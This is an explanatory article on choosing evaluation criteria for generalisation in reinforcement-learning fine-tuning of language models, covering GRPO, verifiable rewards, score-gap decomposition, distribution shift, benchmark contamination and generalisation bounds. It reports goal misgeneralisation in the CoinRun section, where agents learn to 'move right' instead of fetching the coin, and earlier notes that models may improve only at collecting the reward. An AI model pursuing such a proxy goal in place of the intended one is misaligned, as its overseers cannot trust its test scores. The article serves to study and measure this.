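# Choosing evaluation criteria for generalisation in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

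## How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning works and what an evaluation criterion contains

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a method for improving a language model after its initial training. The model writes several answers to each question in a set, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

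When training works, the reward on the training questions goes up. The model may also have become better at questions outside the training set, which is generalisation, or it may only have become better at collecting the reward. The answer depends on how generalisation is measured. A claim such as "accuracy rose from 40% to 55%" depends on the choice of questions, the rule for marking answers and several less visible decisions, which together make up the evaluation criterion.

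### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy and written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to question $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training changes.

Most developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as maximising the probability of each token in the example answer, given the question and the tokens before it. SFT needs a written answer for every question.

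Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarises the training loop as sampling multiple answers to multiple questions, taking a step towards the correct ones, and repeating on the same questions. SFT usually passes over its data once or twice, while a reinforcement-learning run may, by Lambert's account, make hundreds or thousands of passes over a few questions. The reward also tends to come only once, at the end of the answer, so the algorithm has no direct information about which line of a long derivation led to it.

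The reward can come from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two answers' scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predicted probability.

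In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward by checking the model's answer. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the number the model has boxed at the end, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match. For code, the program runs unit tests and returns 1 if all of them pass, though some set-ups give partial credit. The check usually ignores differences of form, so 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer. The team that coined the name in 2024, which included Lambert, had first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but a programming problem can have many correct solutions. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls RLVR "the de facto method" where such checking is possible. *ReSyn* (2026) notes that developers sometimes add a bonus for putting the answer in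 the required format. This is a simple case of reward shaping, which can change which policy is best.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret alone. It may mean that the model did something unusual and good, or that the question was easy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by comparing each answer with the other answers to the same question. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

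$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less probable.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets only about +0.38, while the one wrong answer gets about −2.65. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero in this case. The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can change the probabilities, and it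 penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, although many later projects have dropped that penalty.

Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to every reward, leaves the advantages unchanged, so training does not depend on the scale of the reward. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, GRPO does not exactly maximise the average reward. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that, leaving aside the limit on updates and the drift penalty, GRPO with a 0/1 reward in effect maximises $2\arcsin(\sqrt{\rho})$, where $\rho$ is the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. Compared with maximising the average reward, this gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. For example, a question with $\rho = 0.1$ carries 36% of the weight of a question with $\rho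 = 0.5$ under average reward, and 60% under GRPO. Both functions rise with $\rho$, so the average reward still describes the goal well enough, and the formulas below use it.

### The parts of an evaluation criterion

The first part of an evaluation criterion is the set of test questions, including how many there are and where they came from. If an evaluator used only part of a longer test, the criterion also includes how they chose that part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state these things, along with the expected answer format and any scoring details needed to repeat the test.

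The scoring rule turns an answer into a number. Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals the reference after normalisation and 0 otherwise, while token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Because models write free text, the rule includes an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer to be scored. Lambert warns that scores can plummet when a model doesn't write in the format a test requires. On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options.

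An evaluation criterion also includes a sampling protocol, which sets the wording of the prompt, the length limit, the number of answers per question and the temperature. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The protocol can also include low-level settings such as batch size, the number of questions processed together. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) used temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, and a limit of 3,000 tokens. It also fixed the batch size at 128, because the software produced different outputs for the same question at different batch sizes.

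The number of answers sampled per question can matter far more than that. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, which for independent samples is $1 - (1-\rho)^k$. A model that solves a question 20% of the time ($\rho = 0.2$) has a pass@1 of 0.20 and a pass@8 of 0.83. *CreditAudit* (2026) rightly concludes more generally that capability depends on the interaction setting.

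The way scores are averaged often affects the result. If a model scores 0.80 on a test's 500 algebra questions and 0.50 on its 100 geometry questions, its average is 0.75 when each question counts equally but 0.65 when each subject does.

Finally, a training run saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and the developer has to choose which one to report. Lambert describes teams choosing the best checkpoint on a separate set of evaluations. If they choose it on the same questions that they then report, the score will tend to be too high, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

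With a fixed criterion, evaluators decide all of this before seeing the results and apply the same choices to every model. They have little established practice to follow. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and sought comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026.

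### Three gaps between the training reward and the test score

Let $P$ be the distribution from which the training questions come, meaning the whole population of questions that the same procedure could have produced. Let $r$ be the training reward. The goal of training is a high expected reward:

$$R_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

In words: draw a question from $P$, let the model answer it, score the answer with $r$, and average over many repetitions. The evaluation criterion has the same shape, with its own score $s$ and its own question distribution $Q$:

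$$S_Q = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

The criterion's test questions and averaging method together determine $Q$. Giving geometry equal weight, for example, has the same effect as drawing geometry questions more often. The scoring rule is $s$, the sampling protocol determines how $y$ is generated, and checkpoint selection determines $\theta$.

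Training never has access to all of $P$. It uses a finite set of questions $D$, and the number on a developer's training chart is $R_D$, the average reward on that set. The distance from this number to the test score splits as follows, where $S_P$ is the test's score $s$ on unseen questions from $P$:

$$R_D - S_Q = (R_D - R_P) + (R_P - S_P) + (S_P - S_Q)$$

The split is exact and needs no assumptions about the model, since $R_P$ and $S_P$ are each added once and subtracted once, and so cancel. We can call the three terms the unseen-question gap, the scoring gap and the distribution gap. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) use the same method in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to compare two test sets for image recognition. They keep one scoring rule throughout, so they have no scoring gap.

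Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Questions | Scored by | Average | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions ($D$) | training reward $r$ | 0.82 | |
| Unseen questions from $P$ | training reward $r$ | 0.78 | 0.04 (unseen-question gap) |
| Unseen questions from $P$ | test score $s$ | 0.70 | 0.08 (scoring gap) |
| Questions from $Q$ | test score $s$ | 0.55 | 0.15 (distribution gap) |

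The total fall, from 0.82 to 0.55, is 0.27, which is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.15. Most of the fall in this example has causes other than the model memorising its training questions, but somebody who saw only those two scores might conclude that memorisation explained it.

The unseen-question gap helps in deciding whether to hold questions back from training, and how many. A large gap suggests that the model has learned particular answers, and the remedy is to train on more questions or make fewer passes over them. A gap of 0.04 could be due to chance, because with 500 unseen questions and one answer to each, the 95% margin of error around a score of 0.78 is nearly 0.04 on either side.

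To address the scoring gap, an evaluator has to decide which scoring rule the test should use, and in particular whether the training reward can also serve as the test score. The fall of 0.08 might come from a training reward that gives partial credit when the test requires an exact match. It might also come from sampling, if training draws answers at random and the test takes the most probable one. To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, the evaluator has to use the same sampling method in training and testing.

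The distribution gap raises the question of whether the test should leave the training distribution, and if so, whether $Q$ should differ from $P$ in rule, difficulty or subject. The size of the gap alone doesn't show that training failed to generalise, because the questions in $Q$ may be harder. Testing the model from before training on both distributions shows how much harder they were for it. Suppose it scored 0.36 under $s$ on $P$ and 0.33 on $Q$, a difference of only 0.03. Training added 0.34 on $P$ but 0.22 on $Q$, so 0.12 of the improvement on $P$ did not carry over to $Q$.

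The scoring gap $R_P - S_P$ is meaningful only if $r$ and $s$ share a scale, such as the proportion of answers that are correct. Doubling a reward that runs from 0 to 1 would not change how GRPO trains, but it would change the scoring gap from 0.08 to 0.86. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so the scoring gap is meaningless for them until both numbers are on a common scale.

Gaps can also be negative. If the training reward deducts points for long answers and the test does not, $s$ may be higher than $r$ on the same questions. A scoring gap of −0.15 and a distribution gap of +0.15 would cancel, so the test score would equal the reward on unseen questions even though the model does much worse on $Q$ than on $P$.

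The size of each part also depends on the order of the steps. The split above changes the scoring rule first and the questions second. Suppose the evaluator had instead applied the training reward to $Q$ and found 0.72. Moving from $P$ to $Q$ would then account for a fall of 0.06, and moving from $r$ to $s$ for 0.17. The total is still 0.23, but the scoring rule now appears to be the main cause. Neither order is more correct. They give different results because, in this example, changing the scoring rule lowers the score more on $Q$ than on $P$, which an evaluator can discover only by measuring all four combinations of question set and scoring rule.

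## What "in distribution" and "out of distribution" mean for a fine-tuned language model

Whether a test is in distribution depends on the reference distribution, meaning the questions we compare it with. A test of three-digit multiplication is in distribution for a model trained on three-digit multiplication, but out of distribution for one trained on two-digit multiplication. Neither term means much unless the writer specifies the reference distribution.

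An in-distribution test uses unseen questions drawn in the same way as those in a named reference distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses unseen questions that differ from the reference in a stated way, such as rule, difficulty or subject. The evaluator has to state the difference because almost any two sets of questions differ in some way. For instance, giving geometry more weight in an average changes the distribution but adds nothing new for a model trained on both algebra and geometry, whereas probability questions would be new if its training never covered them.

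### Choosing the reference distribution

"In distribution" and "out of distribution" were easier to define in reinforcement learning before it was applied to language models. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on zero-shot generalisation, in which a policy faces new situations with no further training. One of its examples is Procgen, a set of video games in which a program generates every level. The usual protocol trains a policy on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. A policy trained from scratch has seen only those 200 levels, so they are the only possible reference for what counts as in distribution.

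A language model is usually trained by pretraining on a large amount of text, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, and a question can be new relative to one stage and familiar relative to another. Suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning on string puzzles alone and then tests it on quadratic equations. The test is far out of distribution for the reinforcement-learning stage but ordinary relative to pretraining, since textbooks and homework forums are full of quadratic equations. If the score rises, the model may have learned something from the puzzles that transfers, but it may also have become more reliable at something it could already do, for example by finishing its working before answering.

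Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on language processing, and one of their five headings covers this choice, which they call the locus of the shift. The difference may lie between pretraining data and test data, between fine-tuning data and test data, or at several points at once. They also use the category "assumed shift" for experiments in which researchers claim that training and test data differ but never check. Often they can't check because the model's developer has not released the training data.

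Even when pretraining data is public, it may not be possible to tell whether it included a given test set. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train OPT and OLMo 2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with at most 128 examples, and then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. Those datasets were out of distribution relative to the fine-tuning examples, but the researchers could not establish whether they had appeared in the pretraining data. Two detection methods gave mostly inconclusive results, though they found no sign of outright memorisation, and searching OLMo 2's public pretraining data was harder than the researchers had expected.

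"In distribution" and "out of distribution" are clear only if we specify which training stage they refer to. From here on, both are relative to $P$, the distribution of questions used in reinforcement learning, unless stated otherwise. We use $P$ because the developer controls it and can describe it. However, a question that is out of distribution in this sense may still resemble questions the model saw in earlier training.

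### Kinds of shift

The examples below are invented, and each changes mainly one thing.

| Kind of shift | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Pens cost £3 and notebooks £5. What do two pens and a notebook cost?" | "Find the total bill for one £5 notebook and a pair of £3 pens." |
| Rule | $a \oplus b$ means $2a + b$ | $a \oplus b$ means $a + 2b$ |
| Difficulty | Multiply two three-digit numbers | Multiply two six-digit numbers |
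| Combination of skills | Percentage problems, and separate problems on converting units | Problems that need a percentage and a conversion together |
| Subject | Algebra | Contract law |
| Answer format | Give a number in a box | Choose A, B, C or D |

Hupkes and colleagues classify distribution shifts more formally. They write the distribution of questions $x$ and correct answers $y$ as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. In a covariate shift, the questions change but the correct answer to each stays the same. In a label shift, the questions stay the same but the correct answers change. In a full shift, both change. In RLVR, $p(y \mid x)$ corresponds to the answers the checking program accepts.

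Most rows of the table are covariate shifts. The rule shift could be either kind, depending on the prompt. If every prompt states what $\oplus$ means, the test questions contain new definitions, and a model can answer them by reading those definitions. If no prompt states it, the correct answer to "What is $3 \oplus 4$?" is 10 in training and 11 in the test. A model that answers 10 in the test has learned what its training rewarded, so that answer is not a failure to generalise.

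The answer format raises a similar problem. A prompt that asks for a letter is a new kind of question. If only the format required by the answer extractor changes, the questions are the same, and any fall in the score is part of the scoring gap.

These shifts tend to occur together. A harder word problem is usually longer too, and switching to a law exam changes the vocabulary as well as the subject. Researchers sometimes summarise a shift by the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, but this distance doesn't identify what changed. An evaluator who wants to know that needs questions written specifically to separate these shifts.

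### Exploratory, compositional and transformative generalisation

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such questions with 40 programs that generate mathematics problems and compute the answers. They borrowed a three-way division from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. For each part, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about seven billion parameters, on 1,000 problems.

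*Exploratory* generalisation means applying a known method to a more complex case. For example, a model might train on counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, then be tested on a twelve-sided figure. Sun and colleagues trained on complexity levels 1 and 2 and tested on level 3. On logic-grid puzzles, where the model began at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on new problems at the training levels and by 53 points at level 3. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the training levels but only 8 points at level 3.

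*Compositional* generalisation means combining skills practised separately. In one setting, the model trains on finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials. It must then find the greatest common divisor of $x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1$ and $x^4 - 3x^2 - 4$. The answer is $x^2 + 1$, because the polynomials factor into $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$. Training did not improve performance on this combination. In most other settings, performance on the separate skills improved a great deal, in one case by nearly 70 points, but performance on problems that needed both skills improved little, for example by 6 points. The strongest pairings improved by 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank substantially when the researchers replaced either skill with a neighbouring one.

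*Transformative* generalisation requires a method that training did not reward. A model that has learned to solve cubic equations by testing likely fractions cannot solve $x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$ that way, because the only real root is irrational. Substituting $x = t - 2/t$ turns the equation into $t^5 - 32/t^5 = 4$, which is a quadratic in $t^5$. After training, accuracy on problems of this kind stayed near zero in most settings.

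OMEGA's compositional generalisation resembles what Kirk and colleagues earlier called *combinatorial interpolation*, and its exploratory generalisation resembles what they called *extrapolation*. In their example, a policy trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing it at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation, because it has trained on both values but never together. Testing it at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because it has trained on neither value. The survey by Hupkes and colleagues also lists compositional generalisation as one of its six types, alongside generalisation across tasks, languages and domains. In their scheme, all three of OMEGA's categories are covariate shifts, since the correct answer to a given mathematics problem never changes.

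Transformative generalisation fits these older schemes poorly. An evaluator can verify that a polygon has more sides, or that training never paired two skills, by looking at the questions. But the claim that a question *requires* a new method covers every possible way of solving it, and the OMEGA results show how unreliable such a claim can be. The one notable transformative gain, of 10 points, came from easier variants that the old method could still solve. In the matrix-rank setting, the untrained model already scored 70% on the transformative problems, so whatever method it used was new only relative to $P$. Reinforcement learning then lowered its score on those problems by 30 points while raising its score on the training type by 56, a result that is hard to interpret without distinguishing the two reference distributions.

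### Four hard cases

MATH is a collection of 12,500 competition problems, split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. For a model trained on the whole training split, the test split is about as clear an in-distribution test as exists for language models. But the problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5, and a developer may drop the easy ones from training because the model already solves them every time, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The test split then no longer matches $P$, because it still contains the easy problems. To correct for this, the developer can apply the same filter to the test split or report results for each level separately.

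Harder problems of the same type are out of distribution in difficulty if training included only easier ones. How far they exceed the hardest training problems also matters. When Sun and colleagues trained on levels 1 and 2 of their greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy on level 3 rose from 6% to 10%, while accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3%. Adding levels 3 and 4 to the training left level 5 at 3%. A claim that a model generalises to harder problems is therefore incomplete without the difficulty levels used in training and testing.

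Researchers often test models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, after training them on mathematics. Most of its questions differ from the training problems in both subject and answer format, but several of the 57 subjects are branches of mathematics, so an average over the whole exam mixes these with subjects such as law and medicine. Most of the knowledge MMLU tests comes from pretraining. A steady score on the non-mathematical subjects is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning did not damage what the model knew, but only weak evidence that mathematical training transferred to a subject like law. The score could have held steady without any transfer.

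The worst case is contamination, where a benchmark leaks into the pretraining data. Suppose the MATH test questions were in the pretraining text, perhaps with solutions. They are still unseen questions of the right kind relative to $P$, but the model has already trained on them in pretraining, so they can't serve as an in-distribution or out-of-distribution test of anything it learned there. A gain after reinforcement learning may then come from better recall.

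### Contamination and random rewards

In 2025 this possibility became a matter of dispute for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model used in many reinforcement-learning papers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. On MATH-500, a set of 500 questions from the MATH test split, rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for matching a wrong answer by 24.1.

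A random reward does not depend on the answer, so GRPO's advantages should average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to GRPO's limit on the size of updates, which reinforces what the model already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers with code were more accurate. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. The same uninformative rewards often did not improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

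Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed memorisation as an explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It reproduced none of the questions in a set published after its release. The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and only correct rewards consistently improved performance on them.

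*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later offered a broader explanation, arguing that the odd results appear where the pretrained model is already strong on the task, as measured by pass@k, and disappear where it is weak. Training with correct rewards worked in both cases. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may be strong on a task because it has already seen the questions. Under either one, a gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is poor evidence that it learned new mathematics from the training reward. Evaluators can check a gain by training a second copy of the model with random rewards and measuring how much of the gain remains.

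### A graded series of tests

Synthetic tasks avoid much of this trouble, because a researcher can create questions that nobody has published. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) used synthetic tasks to build a series of tests, each further from the training distribution than the last.

Each prompt contains an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model has to find several different inputs that produce this output. One function replaces each digit with its absolute difference from the next digit, wrapping round at the end. For the output 22, the inputs 20, 31 and 42 all work. Pang and Wang wrote 24 such functions, used 18 for training and held out 6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version of GRPO and tested it on 1,024 prompts at each step.

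| Set | Functions | Digits in the output | Inputs requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18 training functions | 4–6 | 2 |
| Held-out functions | 6 held-out functions | 4–6 | 2 |
| More Answers | 6 held-out functions | 4–6 | 3–6 |
| Longer Outputs | 6 held-out functions | 6–10 | 2 |
| Longer Outputs & More Answers | 6 held-out functions | 6–10 | 3–6 |
| Length Change | 6 others, whose inputs and outputs differ in length | varies | varies |

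The trained model scored about 91–92% on the six held-out functions. Pang and Wang treat this as their in-distribution test, although the model had never trained on those functions. The label is defensible if $P$ is a family of functions from which both groups come. However, they deliberately made the held-out functions easier than the training functions instead of splitting the family at random. Both groups are built from the same basic operations, so the score shows that the model can handle new combinations of those operations.

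Accuracy on More Answers fell only mildly, staying above 80%, partly because the scoring rule gives partial credit. A model that submits the requested number of inputs scores the fraction that are correct and distinct. If each submitted input were right 90% of the time, the expected score would be 0.9 whether the prompt requested two inputs or five. Under an all-or-nothing rule, assuming independent errors, the expected score would fall from 0.81 for two inputs to 0.59 for five with no change in the model's skill.

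Accuracy fell further as the shifts grew, reaching 6% on Length Change. We can't attribute all of this last fall to the change in length, because the Length Change functions also use arithmetic modulo 5 (keeping only the remainder after division by 5), which is rare among the training functions, and the sample prompt that Pang and Wang print requests three inputs for a nine-digit output. The difficulty of each shift also depends on the functions used. When Pang and Wang repeated the experiment with another family of functions, the model did much better with longer outputs and extra answers.

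A second language model labelled each response as *derivation*, which works backwards through the function, or *enumeration*, which guesses whole strings and checks them. Its labels agreed with human ones on 96 of 100 sampled responses. The trained model used derivation in 85% of responses on the held-out functions, but in fewer than half on each of the three hardest sets. In most failures, the model looped through guesses until it hit the token limit, so the length limit in the evaluation criterion also contributed to the low scores.

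Pang and Wang then trained a second model on an equal mix of the original tasks and tasks with one-to-one functions, where each output has exactly one valid input. Guessing rarely works on those, so training rewards derivation more strongly. Both models scored about 91–92% on the held-out functions, but on Length Change the second model averaged 21.7% over three runs and the first averaged 5.3%. Adding more many-to-one functions to the training did not have the same effect, which counts against the idea that variety alone explains the difference.

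Finally, they tested both models on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, which differ in subject from $P$ but are familiar from pretraining. Averaged over six benchmarks, the original Qwen model scored 35.1%, the first trained model 35.9% and the second 39.8%. The second model's rise is weak evidence of transfer from string puzzles to mathematics. Three of the benchmarks are contest papers with only 100 questions between them, and nine extra correct answers on those papers account for nearly nine-tenths of the rise. On MATH-500, neither model's score changed by more than 1.2 points.

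## When a test drawn from the training distribution is enough

The simplest way to test a fine-tuned model is to keep some questions out of training and score the model on those. Such a test has no distribution gap, because the test distribution $Q$ equals the training distribution $P$. It also takes little extra work, since the questions and the checking program already exist.

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model to turn its staff's questions into database queries. It draws 500 questions at random from last month's log, keeps them out of training, and finds that 78% of the model's queries return the right rows. To expect about 78% next month, the firm has to accept three premises:

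- Deployment resembles training: staff will go on asking the same kinds of question in the same proportions.
- The sample is random: the 500 questions are a fair draw from the log, and nobody used them to train or select the model.
- The score is the goal: the proportion of correct queries is what the firm cares about.

Each premise can fail separately. If the firm opens the tool to customers, the questions will change. If an engineer tries twenty checkpoints on the 500 questions and reports the best score, 78% is probably too high. If one wrong query in a hundred corrupts the payroll, the average is the wrong measure.

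When all three hold, the only remaining error is sampling error, which Hoeffding's inequality limits. For scores between 0 and 1 on $m$ randomly drawn questions, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$S_P \ge \hat S_P - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $\hat S_P$ is the average on the test and $S_P$ is the true average over $P$. With 500 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 5.5 percentage points. With 5,000 questions it is 1.7 points. The size of the model and the way the developer trained it do not appear in the formula.

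The formula assumes that the developer chose the model before looking at the test. If the developer uses the test to pick the best of $K$ checkpoints, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(K/\delta)$. On 500 questions, this raises the margin from 5.5 points to 7.7 for twenty checkpoints and to 10 for a thousand.

### Generalisation bounds for RLVR

The same reasoning applies to the training questions, which we can think of as a test that the training algorithm used to choose among an enormous number of possible models. If a developer can write down the change that training made to the model in $C$ bits, there were about $2^C$ possible changes of that length, a number whose natural logarithm is $C \ln 2$. The margin is therefore small when the change has a short description.

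Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, developed this idea for language models. Their method belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes, in which each possible model receives a weight before training, and here shorter descriptions receive more weight. For scores between 0 and 1, with $m$ training questions and $n$ sampled answers to each, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

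$$S_P \ge \hat S_D - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $\hat S_D$ is the average score on the training questions. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ covers the randomness in the model's answers. To handle that randomness, Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used in sampling as a separate input. Each answer then becomes a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the model.

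An ordinary fine-tuned model changes too much for this formula to be useful, so they built a compressed one. They first used RLVR to train a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. They then trained a student to match the teacher's token probabilities, with only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network. Finally, they rounded each of those 3,984 numbers to one of five values. For mathematics, the change fits in 7,726 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

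With 456,285 mathematics questions and 64 answers to each, the formula gives a margin of 8.6 points. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues scored the student on a random 4,096 of those questions, which adds about 2.2 points and brings the margin to roughly 11. The teachers' changes were on average 14,796 times harder to compress. With a description that long, the margin exceeds 10 on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true of every model.

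In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the untrained model's accuracy and 6 to 11 below the student's measured accuracy. This is good evidence against memorisation, at least for these students, because a change of 7,726 bits cannot store the answers to 456,285 questions. The bound can also apply to a score other than the training reward. The database model was trained with rewards of −1, 0 and 1, but the bound applies to its accuracy.

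For most developers, a held-out test is still the better tool. With 5,000 questions it gives a margin of 1.7 points, and it works for both the teacher and the student, which kept only 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The theorem also requires that the starting model did not depend on the training questions. Qwen3.5's pretraining may have included some of the mathematics questions, because they come from a public collection released in 2024 and the model appeared in 2026. If it did, the guarantee does not strictly hold.

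Zhu and colleagues also give a version for a different distribution $Q$:

$$S_Q \ge \hat S_Q - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}}$$

Here $\hat S_Q$ is the average score on $m'$ questions drawn from $Q$, with $n'$ answers to each. The description length $C$ no longer appears because the developer chose the model without using those questions. This is an ordinary held-out test on $Q$, and it needs labelled data, meaning questions from $Q$ whose answers the checking program can score. Scores on $P$ cannot replace this data, because two models could give identical answers to every question that $P$ can produce and different answers to all others, and no formula based only on their scores on $P$ could distinguish them.

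When Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the other three domains, its guaranteed accuracy exceeded the untrained model's accuracy in nine of twelve cases. The mathematics student's guaranteed accuracy was 25.9 points higher than the untrained model's accuracy on general knowledge, while the database student's was 4.0 points lower on mathematics. The margin accounts for about 2.4 of those 4.0 points, so the measured loss was only about 1.6 points.

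### Many policies with one score

The main argument against relying on an in-distribution test starts from the possibility that models agree on $P$ and differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. They describe a held-out test as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same distribution. The contract doesn't cover other data, and the test provides no basis for choosing among the equally good models.

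Underspecification differs from a structural conflict, in which the best in-distribution model has to rely on a misleading feature. In one such conflict, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink carried information that the rest of the image might lack, so ignoring it would have lowered the in-distribution score. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the right features can score just as well, but nothing in the training data favours it.

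D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by retraining a model while changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. If the copies have equal held-out scores but differ on a stress test (a test designed to probe one particular behaviour), the training data did not determine that behaviour. They found such differences in medical imaging, language processing and other applications.

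Pang and Wang's two string-puzzle models are a similar case among language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. It was impossible to tell from their in-distribution scores which one coped better with distant shifts. But the models had trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of changing only the seed.

### The CoinRun agent

The clearest example of the problem comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the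 obstacles.

"Get the coin", "reach the end wall" and "move right" all earn the same reward in the training levels, so a held-out test on more of those levels can't distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these goals by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it, which fits "move right". Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Whether the coin was visible made no clear difference to its estimates.

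Repeating the training would not have exposed the problem, because the agents behaved the same way across several random seeds. "Move right" is apparently easier for the algorithm to learn than "get the coin". Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule.

Even a test with moved coins needs a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude agent that only cycled through rightward moves and jumps. Without that comparison, the trained agent's result might look like partial success.

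More varied training largely fixed the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

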